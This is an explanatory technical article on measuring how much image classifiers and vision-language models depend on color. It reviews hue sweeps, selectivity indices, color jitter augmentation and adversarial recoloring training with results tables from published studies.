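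A high score does not show whether the information comes from the object or the background. Pictures of ships may be blue because of the sea, and pictures of one bird species may be green because it lives in trees. Cropping the image to the object or masking out the background is a better test of whether the object's own color identifies it.

Cropping matters for small objects too. Suppose a signal lamp fills 1% of a picture. When it changes from pure red to pure green, the picture's average red value falls by about 2.6 out of 255, and its average green value rises by the same amount. Ordinary differences between street scenes would hide this change, even though the lamp's color completely determines the label.

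A low score can also be misleading because color may be useful only together with shape. In the 30-class digit test of Lengyel and colleagues, a classifier that knew only the color would have to guess among ten digits and could get at most 10% right. Yet without color, even a classifier that recognized every digit would get two thirds of the answers wrong.

### Shifting the hue of test images

A hue sweep tests a trained network without retraining it. A program shifts the hue of every test image by the same angle, measures the network's accuracy, and repeats this in steps from −180 to 180 degrees. Plotted against the angle, the accuracies form a curve, with the original images at zero degrees.

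Lengyel and colleagues ran such sweeps on eight benchmarks in 2023. The table gives their results for ordinary ResNets trained without color jitter. The hue-shifted figures are averages over all angles. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette found when they retrained on grayscale.

| Dataset | Original images | Hue-shifted images | Change after grayscale retraining |
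|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% | 13.4% | – |
| Oxford Pets | 69.9% | 37.6% | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 47.0% | 0.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% | 55.6% | +0.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 71.6% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| STL-10 | 83.8% | 67.6% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 85.3% | −0.6 |

A drop in accuracy in the hue-shifted column shows that the trained network relies on color, but it does not show that the task needs color. On Stanford Cars, for example, accuracy fell by 21 points when the hues changed, yet a network that had never seen color did at least as well as one that had. Shape was enough to recognize the cars, but the color network had learned to use color as well. The two studies trained their networks separately, so differences of a point or so between them mean little, but the contrast between a 21-point fall and no loss is much larger than that.

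Flowers-102, a benchmark of 102 flower species, had the largest drop in accuracy, but color may matter less there than one would expect. Lengyel and colleagues describe a network with grayscale input as about as robust as one trained with jitter, which averaged 68.4% over the hue shifts. If the grayscale network scored about the same, it did no worse than the ordinary color network did on unaltered flowers. A network may still need color to identify some species, which is another reason to compare the classes separately.

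The drop in accuracy also depends on how the network was trained. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, tested color-trained networks on grayscale images. On flowers, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 16.9% for a network trained from scratch, and from 97.4% to 64.8% for one pretrained on ImageNet. The difference comes from what each network had learned to use, not from how much information color carries in the dataset, since the flowers and classes were the same for both.

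Some of the fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with class colors. A hue shift of 180 degrees turns pure yellow into pure blue, which lowers its gray level from 226 to 29 and can change the pattern of light and dark in the picture. Some programs rotate the red, green and blue values directly, which can push them outside the valid range, and the program then clips them. Shifts of exactly 120 degrees in either direction avoid clipping because they only swap the three channels, so it is worth checking that the results at those shifts fit the rest of the curve.

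The opposite mistake is also possible, because a network trained with strong jitter may ignore hue even where it would have been useful. A flat curve shows only that the network ignores hue. The sweep is therefore best for describing a particular model and cannot be used to decide how wide a bound should be.

### Classes that rely on color and classes that need it

Test-time changes can still suggest which classes to examine more closely. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) ran GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, on grayscale copies of the validation images and compared the results by group. Performance fell by 67 points for prepared dishes, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles and not at all for electronic equipment. The vehicles and devices in the training images came in many colors, so the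 network had to learn other features.

The largest drop they mention was 84 points, for lifeboats. Tennis balls lost 58 points and lipsticks 42. People can recognize these objects by their distinctive shapes, without color, but the training images mostly showed them in one color, and the network had learned to depend on it. The network therefore probably doesn't need color to recognize lifeboats, even though it relies on it. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest adding grayscale copies or differently colored examples for such classes, but they think color remains necessary for classes such as green snakes, which otherwise look much like other snakes. Because lifeboats are one of 1,000 equally common classes, their 84-point loss lowers the ImageNet average by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to reveal the problem.

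*Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) provides a similar list by adding color instead of removing it. The paper used a program to guess the colors of grayscale ImageNet pictures and measured which classes an existing network then recognized better. Green snakes, oranges and goldfinches were among the classes that improved most. Some other classes lost accuracy because the program chose a plausible but wrong color.

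All these lists come from changing only the test images, so they show the classes for which the trained model relies on color. Retraining without color would show which of these classes need it, because their accuracy would stay low. If accuracy recovers for lifeboats but not for green snakes, a wide color bound is reasonable for lifeboats but not for green snakes.

Another way to test whether color carries class information is to have people classify the images in grayscale. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), volunteers and three networks sorted color and grayscale photographs into 16 broad categories. Without color, the networks' accuracy fell by 4.8% on average, while the volunteers' fell by 1.9%, which was not statistically significant. Shape is enough for people to recognize categories like these. The same test could work for a specialized dataset if the people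 know the classes well, such as birdwatchers labeling grayscale photographs of birds. If removing color makes them confuse two species, a network is likely to have trouble with those species too.

### The color selectivity index

A color selectivity index describes single neurons instead of the whole network. A neuron here is one of the network's feature detectors, and its activation is the strength of its response to part of an image. Zini and colleagues (2022) use the formula

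$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w'_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

To calculate the index, a program finds the $N$ image patches that activate the neuron most. The neuron's activation on color patch $j$, as a share of its maximum, is $w_j$, and its activation on a grayscale copy of the same patch is $w'_j$. If the color activations add up to 80 and the grayscale ones to 48, the index is 1 − 48/80, or 0.4. A neuron that responds equally to both has an index of 0, and one that doesn't respond to the grayscale copies has an index of 1.

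Zini and colleagues call a neuron highly color selective if its color selectivity index is above 0.25 and basically colorblind if it is below 0.1. They took these thresholds from earlier work on the index. Values in between are harder to interpret. Reporting the share of neurons in each range for each layer is more informative than reporting one average for the network.

The average index can still help compare datasets. Lengyel and colleagues calculated it for the ordinary network trained on each of several datasets. Color equivariant layers tended to help even late in the network when the average was high, but not when it was low. Someone considering such a network could therefore use the index to decide how many of its layers should preserve color.

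Like the hue sweep, the index measures reliance on color, not whether color is needed. For example, Alsallakh and colleagues found that in one layer of GoogLeNet, the neuron most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects, while the next three responded to dots, bumps and roughly triangular shapes. The red-responsive neuron would have a high index, but this does not show whether the other three could identify strawberries without that neuron.

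The index also fails to capture selectivity for white, gray and black. If a neuron responds mainly to white surfaces, the image patches that activate it most strongly have almost no color, so converting them to grayscale changes little and its index is close to zero. That neuron may still be the one that distinguishes a white bird from a brown one.

Published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the same name for a different quantity. It averages a neuron's preferred patches into one picture and measures the angle, in degrees, between the main direction of that picture's colors and the black-to-white axis. The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.1 therefore do not apply to it.

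### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures or match pictures with text. Most users cannot retrain a large one on grayscale images, but they can compare its answers on color and grayscale copies of the same pictures. This at least measures how much the model relies on color.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on questions about color, using images in color and in grayscale. On most tasks, most models were less accurate without color. On optical illusions and pictures of camouflaged objects, however, most were more accurate without it, because color had misled them. When the task was to count the colors in a picture, about half of the models improved without color and half got worse. This result is probably weak evidence about their use of color, since a comparison with grayscale is informative only if the model can do the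 task, and even the best model got only 43.1% of these multiple-choice questions right with color.

Liang and colleagues also ran a hue test on 493 pictures, with questions whose answers did not depend on color. They shifted the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. Recoloring the object and the background separately is a useful addition to an ordinary hue sweep because it can show which of the two a model relies on.

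A model passed on a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine altered versions. GPT-4o passed on 46.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2 Flash on 70.7% and the best open model, InternVL2.5-78B, on 86.2%. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are mainly useful as examples of the method. Even if color had no effect, a model that was right 95% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would pass on only about 60% of the pictures, so accuracy at each hue would be easier to interpret.

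Asking a model to name colors is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model from 2021 that matches pictures with captions. They showed it simple shapes on plain backgrounds and had it choose the shape's color. When a white, gray or black shape was on a colored background, CLIP chose the background's color more than 99% of the time. In another test, each picture showed the name of one color written in a different color on a white background. CLIP chose the written word in 81.1% of cases and the color of the letters in 16.7%. If CLIP were used to sort products by color, it could therefore sort them by the color named on the label instead of the color of the product.

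## What random color augmentation costs

Random color augmentation has lowered accuracy on flowers, birds and produce in some experiments and raised it in others. The result depends on whether the network learns from labels, on the size and number of its images, and on what the augmentation includes. Many training recipes add random grayscale conversion to color jitter, and the two can have quite different effects.

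### Self-supervised training on 32-pixel pictures

Zini and colleagues studied color jitter in self-supervised learning, mainly with SimSiam, a method that trains a network without labels to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. They varied only the color changes, and the alterations always included cropping, flipping and blurring. They then froze the network and used labels to train a linear classifier on its features. The classifier's accuracy measures how useful the features are for a given task.

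In their first experiment, the researchers trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. They tested its features on CIFAR-100 and on Flowers-102, with the flower pictures shrunk to the same size. "Default jitter" in the table means random changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, plus random grayscale conversion. Planckian Jitter tints the whole picture as a warmer or cooler light would, and also changes brightness and contrast.

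| Color changes during training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Default jitter | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Default jitter without grayscale | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Hue and saturation only | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Color of the light only | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| Planckian Jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |

On flowers, default jitter gave the lowest accuracy, 6.5 points below no color augmentation and 12.75 points below Planckian Jitter. The paper's text attributes the 12.75-point gain to removing color augmentation, but its table shows that gain for Planckian Jitter. On CIFAR-100, default jitter gave the highest accuracy, by more than 12 points.

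Grayscale conversion accounts for nearly all of both effects. On both datasets, default jitter without it left accuracy within half a point of training with no color change. The usual settings may explain this. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a hue setting of 0.1, which shifts hue by up to 36 degrees either way, and turned each copy gray with a probability of 0.2. At that rate, about a third of all pairs have one color copy and one gray copy, and color doesn't help match them. When both copies keep their color, their hues differ by at most 72 degrees, so approximate color still helps match them.

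The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Zini and colleagues used one fixed random seed, and some of the results are hard to explain. For example, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by about 10 points when training used only hue and saturation changes or only brightness and contrast changes, but not when it used both. The main difference, between Planckian Jitter and default jitter, is more reliable because the researchers repeated the comparison with three other self-supervised methods. Planckian Jitter was better on flowers each time, by 1.4 to 13.7 points, and default jitter was better on CIFAR-100 by 3.9 to 9.2 points.

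### Larger pictures

The accuracy loss on flowers disappeared when the pictures were larger. Zini and colleagues trained more networks on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They tested the networks' features on flowers, the CUB birds, VegFru (292 kinds of vegetables and fruit) and T1K+, a collection of color textures.

| Color changes during training, 64 pixels | Flowers | Birds | Produce | Textures |
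|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 18.8% | 24.1% | 35.8% |
| Default jitter | 46.3% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Default jitter without grayscale | 40.4% | 21.9% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Planckian Jitter | 52.4% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 32.5% |

Compared with no color change, default jitter now raised accuracy by 8.6 points on flowers and made little difference on birds and produce. Only textures lost accuracy, by 9.8 points. Leaving out grayscale conversion raised accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points on birds, produce and textures but lowered it by 5.9 points on flowers, so grayscale conversion is not always harmful.

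At 224 pixels, with a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, default jitter also overtook Planckian Jitter on flowers and produce.

| Test, 224 pixels | Default jitter | Planckian Jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| Produce | 67.6% | 65.8% |
| Birds | 54.5% | 56.3% |
| Textures | 71.4% | 77.4% |

The produce result is surprising because Zini and colleagues name vegetables as a case where color is critical. But the task in VegFru is to identify the type of vegetable or fruit in a picture, and shape is often enough for that. A test of ripeness might well come out differently. There was also no run without color changes at this size, so the table compares two augmentations but doesn't show how much either one reduces accuracy.

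Zini and colleagues suggest that large pictures show shape and texture so clearly that color adds little. In one of two tests of this on flowers, they gave grayscale pictures to the 224-pixel networks. The network trained with default jitter still identified 89.5% of them, down from 92.7% in color, so a network can identify most of these flowers without color. The accuracy of the network trained with Planckian Jitter fell from 89.0% to 21.4%.

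In the other test, they shrank the pictures and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail.

| Size before enlarging | Default jitter | Planckian Jitter |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels (unchanged) | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| 128 pixels | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| 64 pixels | 49.2% | 70.1% |
| 32 pixels | 7.7% | 23.1% |

The network trained with default jitter depended more on fine detail, as the explanation predicts. But both networks had learned from sharp pictures, so the test shows what they relied on, not which training would work best for small pictures. The three main experiments also used different training data, and the last one used a larger network, so picture size may not be the only reason for the reversal.

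There is separate evidence that self-supervised learning needs detail. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, trained networks on reduced-resolution ImageNet pictures and tested the features on the originals. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, halving the resolution lowered accuracy by about 15 points and quartering it lowered accuracy by about 34. Accuracy fell much less when networks were trained with labels. Shape features learned from tiny pictures may be too poor to make up for lost color.

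I would expect differences of a point or two at 224 pixels to be mostly noise.

The paper reports three full-size flower scores for default jitter, ranging from 91.9% to 93.2%, so the 1.8-point differences on birds and produce are weak evidence. The 6-point difference on textures is more convincing.

### Training with labels

Lengyel and colleagues trained the ordinary ResNets from their hue sweeps on labeled images, with and without color jitter. The last column gives the average accuracy of the networks trained with jitter when the hue of the test images shifts.

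| Dataset | No jitter | Jitter | Change in points | Jitter, hue-shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% | 80.6% | +4.1 | 80.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 69.9% | 72.7% | +2.8 | 72.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 71.6% | 73.9% | +2.3 | 73.6% |
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% | 68.8% | +2.0 | 68.4% |
| STL-10 | 83.8% | 83.9% | +0.1 | 83.7% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 69.4% | −0.3 | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.0% | −0.7 | 92.9% |
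| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 69.2% | −2.1 | 69.1% |

Jitter made these networks almost insensitive to hue, yet accuracy on unaltered pictures rose clearly on four datasets, including flowers. Color reveals little about a car's model, so the gain on cars makes sense, but the gain on flowers is harder to explain if color helps to identify them.

The number of training pictures per class may be the reason. The four datasets that gained have about a hundred or fewer, and the usual training set for Flowers-102 has only ten. With so few examples, a network can easily learn accidental colors, such as the background of one photograph, and jitter makes this harder. The other four datasets have at least 500 per class, but two of them, the CIFAR datasets, also have much smaller pictures, so the number of examples may not explain the whole pattern.

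If the benefit comes from variety, other kinds of augmentation should help too. Lengyel and colleagues also tried AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of a picture into one. Without jitter, AugMix raised accuracy on flowers to 75.5%, compared with 68.8% for jitter. The network still relied on color, since its accuracy on hue-shifted flowers was only 16.0%. On CIFAR-100, AugMix raised accuracy to 72.6%, whereas jitter lowered it. This suggests that jitter helped on flowers by adding variety, and that the network could have benefited without losing color information.

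### Why the results differ

On CIFAR-100, default color jitter raised accuracy by 18 points in self-supervised training, but jitter lowered it by 2 points in training with labels. Labels probably explain most of this difference. Without them, a network needs strong color changes to stop it from matching copies of an image by color alone. A network trained with labels has to group different images of the same class, which often differ in color anyway, so jitter helps less and the loss of color information is more noticeable.

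Color changes also need cropping to be useful in self-supervised learning. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the two together gave 56.3% accuracy and color changes alone gave 18.8%. A possible reason, based on the paper's mathematical model, is that when a crop contains only one kind of content, such as fur, adding a color change halves the smallest distance between copies of two different pictures of the same class. This makes the pictures easier for the network to group. For color-defined classes, the same mechanism could presumably bring pictures of different classes together.

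The results on flowers conflict less if we exclude grayscale conversion. Zini and colleagues found that jitter without grayscale raised accuracy by 0.5 points over no color change at 32 pixels and by 2.7 points at 64 pixels. Lengyel and colleagues found that jitter alone raised it by 2.0 points when training with labels at 224 pixels. The clear loss came from adding grayscale conversion at 32 pixels, where little of a petal's shape is visible.

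When Lengyel and colleagues used stronger hue jitter for an ordinary ResNet, the network became robust to a wider range of hue shifts, and its accuracy on flowers also rose somewhat. That accuracy is an average over 102 species, however, so a few species that differ mainly in color could still have lost accuracy.

### Species recognition

Xiao and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to invariance differently. They trained a ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a self-supervised method that also teaches the network to tell different pictures apart. Their modified version adds a training goal that the network can meet only by keeping information about how a copy was recolored. Both networks in the table below trained with color jitter, random grayscale, and a similar extra goal for rotation, but only the second had the color goal.

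| Test | Without the color goal | With the color goal |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2019, 1,010 species | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Flowers-102, ten labeled pictures per species | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 80.2% | 79.2% |

The comparison is useful because both networks were trained with color jitter, but only one had to preserve color information. Preserving it raised accuracy by 4 points on iNaturalist, which covers many kinds of organisms, but only 1.5 on flowers. The 0.8-point gain on birds is inconclusive, since the standard error with 5,794 test pictures is about 0.6 points. No run on these datasets omitted color jitter, so the results do not show whether removing it would have helped.

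Some of the gain may also come from adding an extra training goal of any kind. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave the classifier additional color-sensitive features, and its accuracy on iNaturalist rose from 38.5% to 42.9%. Texture-sensitive features raised it about as much, to 43.0%. On flowers, the color features helped less than those for texture or rotation.

Cole and colleagues doubt that jitter is the main reason self-supervised networks do poorly on closely related species. On iNat21, which has 10,000 species, SimCLR was about 30 points less accurate than training with labels. The gap was small for broad groups such as plants and animals and grew as the labels became more specific. They considered whether jitter had destroyed the necessary color information, but found a similar, smaller pattern on ImageNet, for which SimCLR's developers had tuned the jitter. They suggest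 instead that SimCLR's training groups pictures by overall resemblance and misses subtle features. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because settings that are good for ImageNet on average can still harm some of its classes.

*Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (Moummad, Zaher and colleagues, 2026) compared several augmentation recipes for small networks trained with SimCLR on 4,271 plant species. The best recipe included color jitter and reached 10.35% accuracy. Adding random grayscale lowered accuracy to 9.83%, a small drop but larger than the test set's sampling error of about 0.2 points. Cropping and flipping alone gave 3.70%. The paper did not test the best recipe with only jitter removed, so jitter's contribution is unknown.

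### Large pretrained models

Augmentation matters less for large models that learn from many pictures. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) tested this in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* with DINOv2, a self-supervised method for large vision models. They trained one model with the original recipe, which alters each copy of a picture separately, including with color jitter, grayscale and blur. For a second model, they applied the same changes to every copy of a picture, which keeps the variety but does not require the model to ignore the changes. They trained a third model only on cropped and resized pictures.

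| Test | Separate changes | Shared changes | Crop and resize only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.3% |
| Logos (FlickrLogos32) | 80.1% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Retail products (RP2K) | 92.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on traffic signs fell by 4.0 points under the third recipe, which has no color changes, even though signs are color-coded and might be expected to benefit most. Most signs also have a distinctive shape or symbol, and the original changes may have helped the model recognize signs in poor light. Sharing the changes lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and removing them lowered it by another 2.6, so variety seems to have mattered more than invariance. The third recipe also left out blur and mirror images, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of color. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the dataset, which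 agrees with the gains Lengyel and colleagues found on small datasets.

Pretraining does not protect a model from later training with extreme color jitter if the task depends on color. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a pretrained model, to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. One version was trained with hue shifts of up to 180 degrees either way and wide changes in saturation and brightness. Another was trained with the same saturation and brightness changes but no hue shifts.

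| Training | Success, normal light | Success, colored spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Jitter over all hues | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Same jitter, fixed hue | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Each figure comes from 80 attempts and has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points, so the 30-point loss in normal light is well beyond chance. After training with jitter over all hues, the robot took the ball of the wrong color in 37 of its 41 failures. It picked the right ball 39 times, about as often as if it had chosen at random. With a fixed hue, it never took the wrong ball in normal light. The vision part of SmolVLA stayed frozen during training, so the later layers had probably learned to ignore color information they still received.

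The result was less clear for a second pretrained model, π0.5, which often confused the colors even without augmentation. It succeeded 47.5% of the time without augmentation, 40.0% with jitter over all hues and 51.3% with a fixed hue. These differences are within the margin of error.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. On one set of simulated tasks, SmolVLA succeeded 89.4% of the time without augmentation and 89.8% with jitter over all hues. Those tasks rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by color. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to grayscale, success fell to 10.0% without augmentation but stayed at 90.5% with jitter.

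## What adversarial color training costs

Adversarial color training lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in an experiment on CIFAR-10. A broader kind of training that allowed every hue left an ImageNet network 16.1 points below an ordinary one. Most of that loss probably had little to do with color, because 13.7 of the points came from an earlier step, pixel-norm training, which is adversarial training on small, separate changes to each pixel.

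### How ReColorAdv recolors a picture

ReColorAdv is the name that Laidlaw and Feizi gave their recoloring attack. It searches for one smooth function that changes every color in the picture and makes the classifier fail:

1. The program converts each pixel to CIELUV and rescales the three axes to $L/100$, $(U+100)/200$ and $(V+100)/200$.
2. It lays a grid over this color space, with 16 levels of lightness and 32 steps along each color axis, and stores a shift for each grid point. A color between grid points gets a weighted average of the shifts at the eight points around it.
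3. It recolors the picture, runs the classifier, and adjusts the shifts to lower the objective below.
4. It cuts off any shift that exceeds 0.06 along one of the rescaled axes.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a hundred times and keeps the most successful version.

The objective is

$$M(f(x), y) + 0.05 \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in N(j)} \lVert d_j - d_k \rVert$$

Here $f(x)$ is the recolored picture, and $M$ is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class, or zero once another class is ahead. The shift at grid point $j$ is $d_j$, and $N(j)$ is the set of neighboring grid points. The first term pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer, and the second keeps similar colors moving together. The lightness grid is coarse for a similar reason. With more levels, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

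Laidlaw and Feizi took an ordinary ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 50 epochs. Half the pictures in each batch were unaltered and half were recolored. The unaltered half probably helped preserve clean accuracy, since the standard adversarial training objective uses only altered pictures.

The bound of 0.06 is narrow for vivid colors. (The paper also converts it to 3 units of U and V, but its own formula gives 12.) On a standard screen, pure red and pure green are about 1.3 apart on the rescaled U axis, so any allowed change is far too small to turn one into the other. But near gray, a change within the same bound can move a color to the opposite hue. So if this training causes conflicting labels, they are more likely between two dull-colored birds than between two signal lamps.

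### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of six networks on unaltered pictures, under ReColorAdv, and under a pixel attack that can change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255. TRADES is a version of pixel-norm training that balances accuracy on the original picture against keeping the network's outputs similar for the original and altered pictures.

| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixel attack |
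|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Pixel-norm | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary, grayscale input | 88.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv, grayscale input | 85.8% | 38.9% | 4.2% |

Training on recolored pictures reduced clean accuracy from 92.2% to 88.7%, which means about 45% more errors on ordinary photographs. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 45.8%, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the test pictures. A network that withstood every allowed recoloring might well lose more clean accuracy than this one did.

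The result also depends on how many rounds the attack runs. The figures in the table come from attacks with 300 rounds. With 100 rounds, the number used in training, the network trained on ReColorAdv scored 50.2% instead of 45.8%.

A small loss of clean accuracy can also mean that the training did not work well, so clean accuracy is hard to interpret without robust accuracy. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on recoloring and pixel changes combined, its clean accuracy was 88.5%, almost the same as that of a network trained on recoloring alone. But its accuracy was only 19.5% under ReColorAdv and 5.2% under the combined attack. The network may have learned mainly from the unaltered half of each batch because the other half was too hard.

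### Grayscale conversion as a defense

Laidlaw and Feizi tested a seemingly simpler defense, training networks on grayscale pictures so that color could not mislead them, and found that it gave almost no protection. Accuracy under attack was only 4.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points to 88.3%, slightly lower than after training on ReColorAdv.

The reason is probably that ReColorAdv also changes lightness. The shift depends on the original color, so the attack can lighten the greens in a picture and darken the reds, which creates a new pattern of light and dark in the grayscale version. Grayscale would protect a classifier completely against recolorings that left every gray level unchanged, but ordinary hue shifts also change some gray levels.

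The 3.9-point loss is also larger than the 0.6-point loss that Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette found when they retrained a different ResNet on grayscale CIFAR-10. How much a network needs color on this benchmark seems to depend on the network and how it was trained.

Combining grayscale input with training on ReColorAdv gave a clean accuracy of 85.8%, lower than with either measure alone. Grayscale input contains no hue or saturation, yet the training still lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, from 88.3% to 85.8%. With color input, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Much of the loss may therefore come from learning to withstand changes in lightness, or from adversarial training in general, and only a smaller part from giving up color. This estimate is rough because the two losses differ by only one point and each comes from a single pair of networks.

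### Training on every hue

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to withstand six kinds of change at once. They call the method generalized adversarial training. It allows the following ranges:

| Change | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Contrast | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
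| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Rotation of the picture | −10° to 10° |
| Separate change to each pixel | up to 4 steps of 255 on ImageNet, 8 on CIFAR-10 |

The program applies the six changes one after another, and their order affects how much damage they do. The simpler version of the method picks a random order for each batch, while a second version searches for the most damaging order. For each change, the program starts from a random amount within the range and takes seven steps of the usual worst-case search. The next change starts from the resulting picture. After all six, the model trains on the final picture with the original label.

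The allowed hue shifts cover the whole color circle, so they can turn one class into another when the classes differ only in hue. For example, two pictures of a signal lamp on a black background might be identical except that the lamp's hue is 0 degrees (red) in one and 120 degrees (green) in the other. Shifting the red lamp's hue by 120 degrees produces the green picture, but the program still labels it "red". The 180-degree bound exceeds the full 120 degrees between the lamps, not just half that gap, so a classifier that keeps the correct label for one picture across the whole range must mislabel the other.

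The ranges for saturation, brightness and contrast are comparatively modest. An engineer could copy these and still choose a much smaller range for hue.

### Results on ImageNet

Hsiung and colleagues compared three 50-layer ResNets. "Five changes" in the table means the worst combination they found of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

| Training | Unaltered | Worst hue | Five changes | Pixel attack |
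|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Pixel-norm | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 28.9% |
| Generalized | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 20.9% |

Under the worst hue, the network with generalized training was about as accurate as the ordinary one (51.0% and 50.9%). It lost far fewer of its correct answers when the hue changed, but it had fewer to begin with, because the training had lowered its clean accuracy by 16.1 points. That loss would not be worthwhile if hue shifts were the only concern. The training did help when several changes occurred together, raising accuracy from 20.6% to 38.9%.

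The accuracies under the worst hue may be too high for all three networks, because the search may have missed the most harmful hues. Hue is a single number, so a program could try 36 evenly spaced hues for each picture and keep the worst. Hsiung and colleagues instead started from a random hue and took up to ten steps. In training, their formula gives a step of about 64 degrees, which is large enough to skip a narrow range of harmful hues. They show that their search finds more failures than a grid when both search over five combined changes, but they do not report this comparison for hue alone.

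There is also a discrepancy in the description of the hue shift. The formula cuts the shifted hue off at 0 and 360 degrees instead of letting it wrap around the circle. If the program does the same, a large shift turns many different hues into the same red, which removes more color information than a rotation would. The red lamp in the example above can become green either way.

### Separating the cost of color from the rest

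The 16.1-point difference includes the effect of pixel-norm training, because Hsiung and colleagues started color training from a network that had already gone through it. They did this because training from scratch was unstable and mostly led to lower clean accuracy. The comparison with a pixel-norm network is therefore more informative, and it shows a difference of 2.4 points on ImageNet. The difference varies considerably on other benchmarks. SVHN, in the last row, consists of photographs of house numbers.

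| Benchmark and network | Ordinary | Pixel-norm | Generalized | Change from pixel-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% | −2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.3% | −4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 94.0% | 84.9% | 83.4% | −1.5 |
| SVHN, wide ResNet | 95.4% | 90.3% | 93.4% | +3.1 |

The gain on house numbers is plausible, since a digit's color carries no information about which digit it is. But the last column does not isolate the effect of color on any of these benchmarks, because the additional training varied hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation together and continued the pixel changes. Extra training time alone can also raise accuracy. For the wide networks, the pixel-norm column comes from TRADES, whereas generalized training used the standard objective.

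The 2.4 points could underestimate the accuracy lost to the new changes. During generalized training, accuracy under the pixel attack fell from 28.9% to 20.9% on ImageNet. Networks that lose some pixel robustness often regain clean accuracy, and such a gain would hide part of the loss from color. Measuring that loss directly would require two training runs from the same starting network, one with the hue range and one without, which Hsiung and colleagues do not report.

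They compared worst-case changes with random ones on CIFAR-10. For the random version, they applied random amounts of the five changes to the training pictures in advance, then continued pixel-norm training from a TRADES network. Clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 83.4% for generalized training, and accuracy under the five worst-case changes was 47.5%, compared with 67.8%. Searching for the worst changes therefore lowered clean accuracy by another 2 points and raised accuracy under those changes by about 20 points. This agrees with the worked example for hue and shape, although hue is again only one of several changes.

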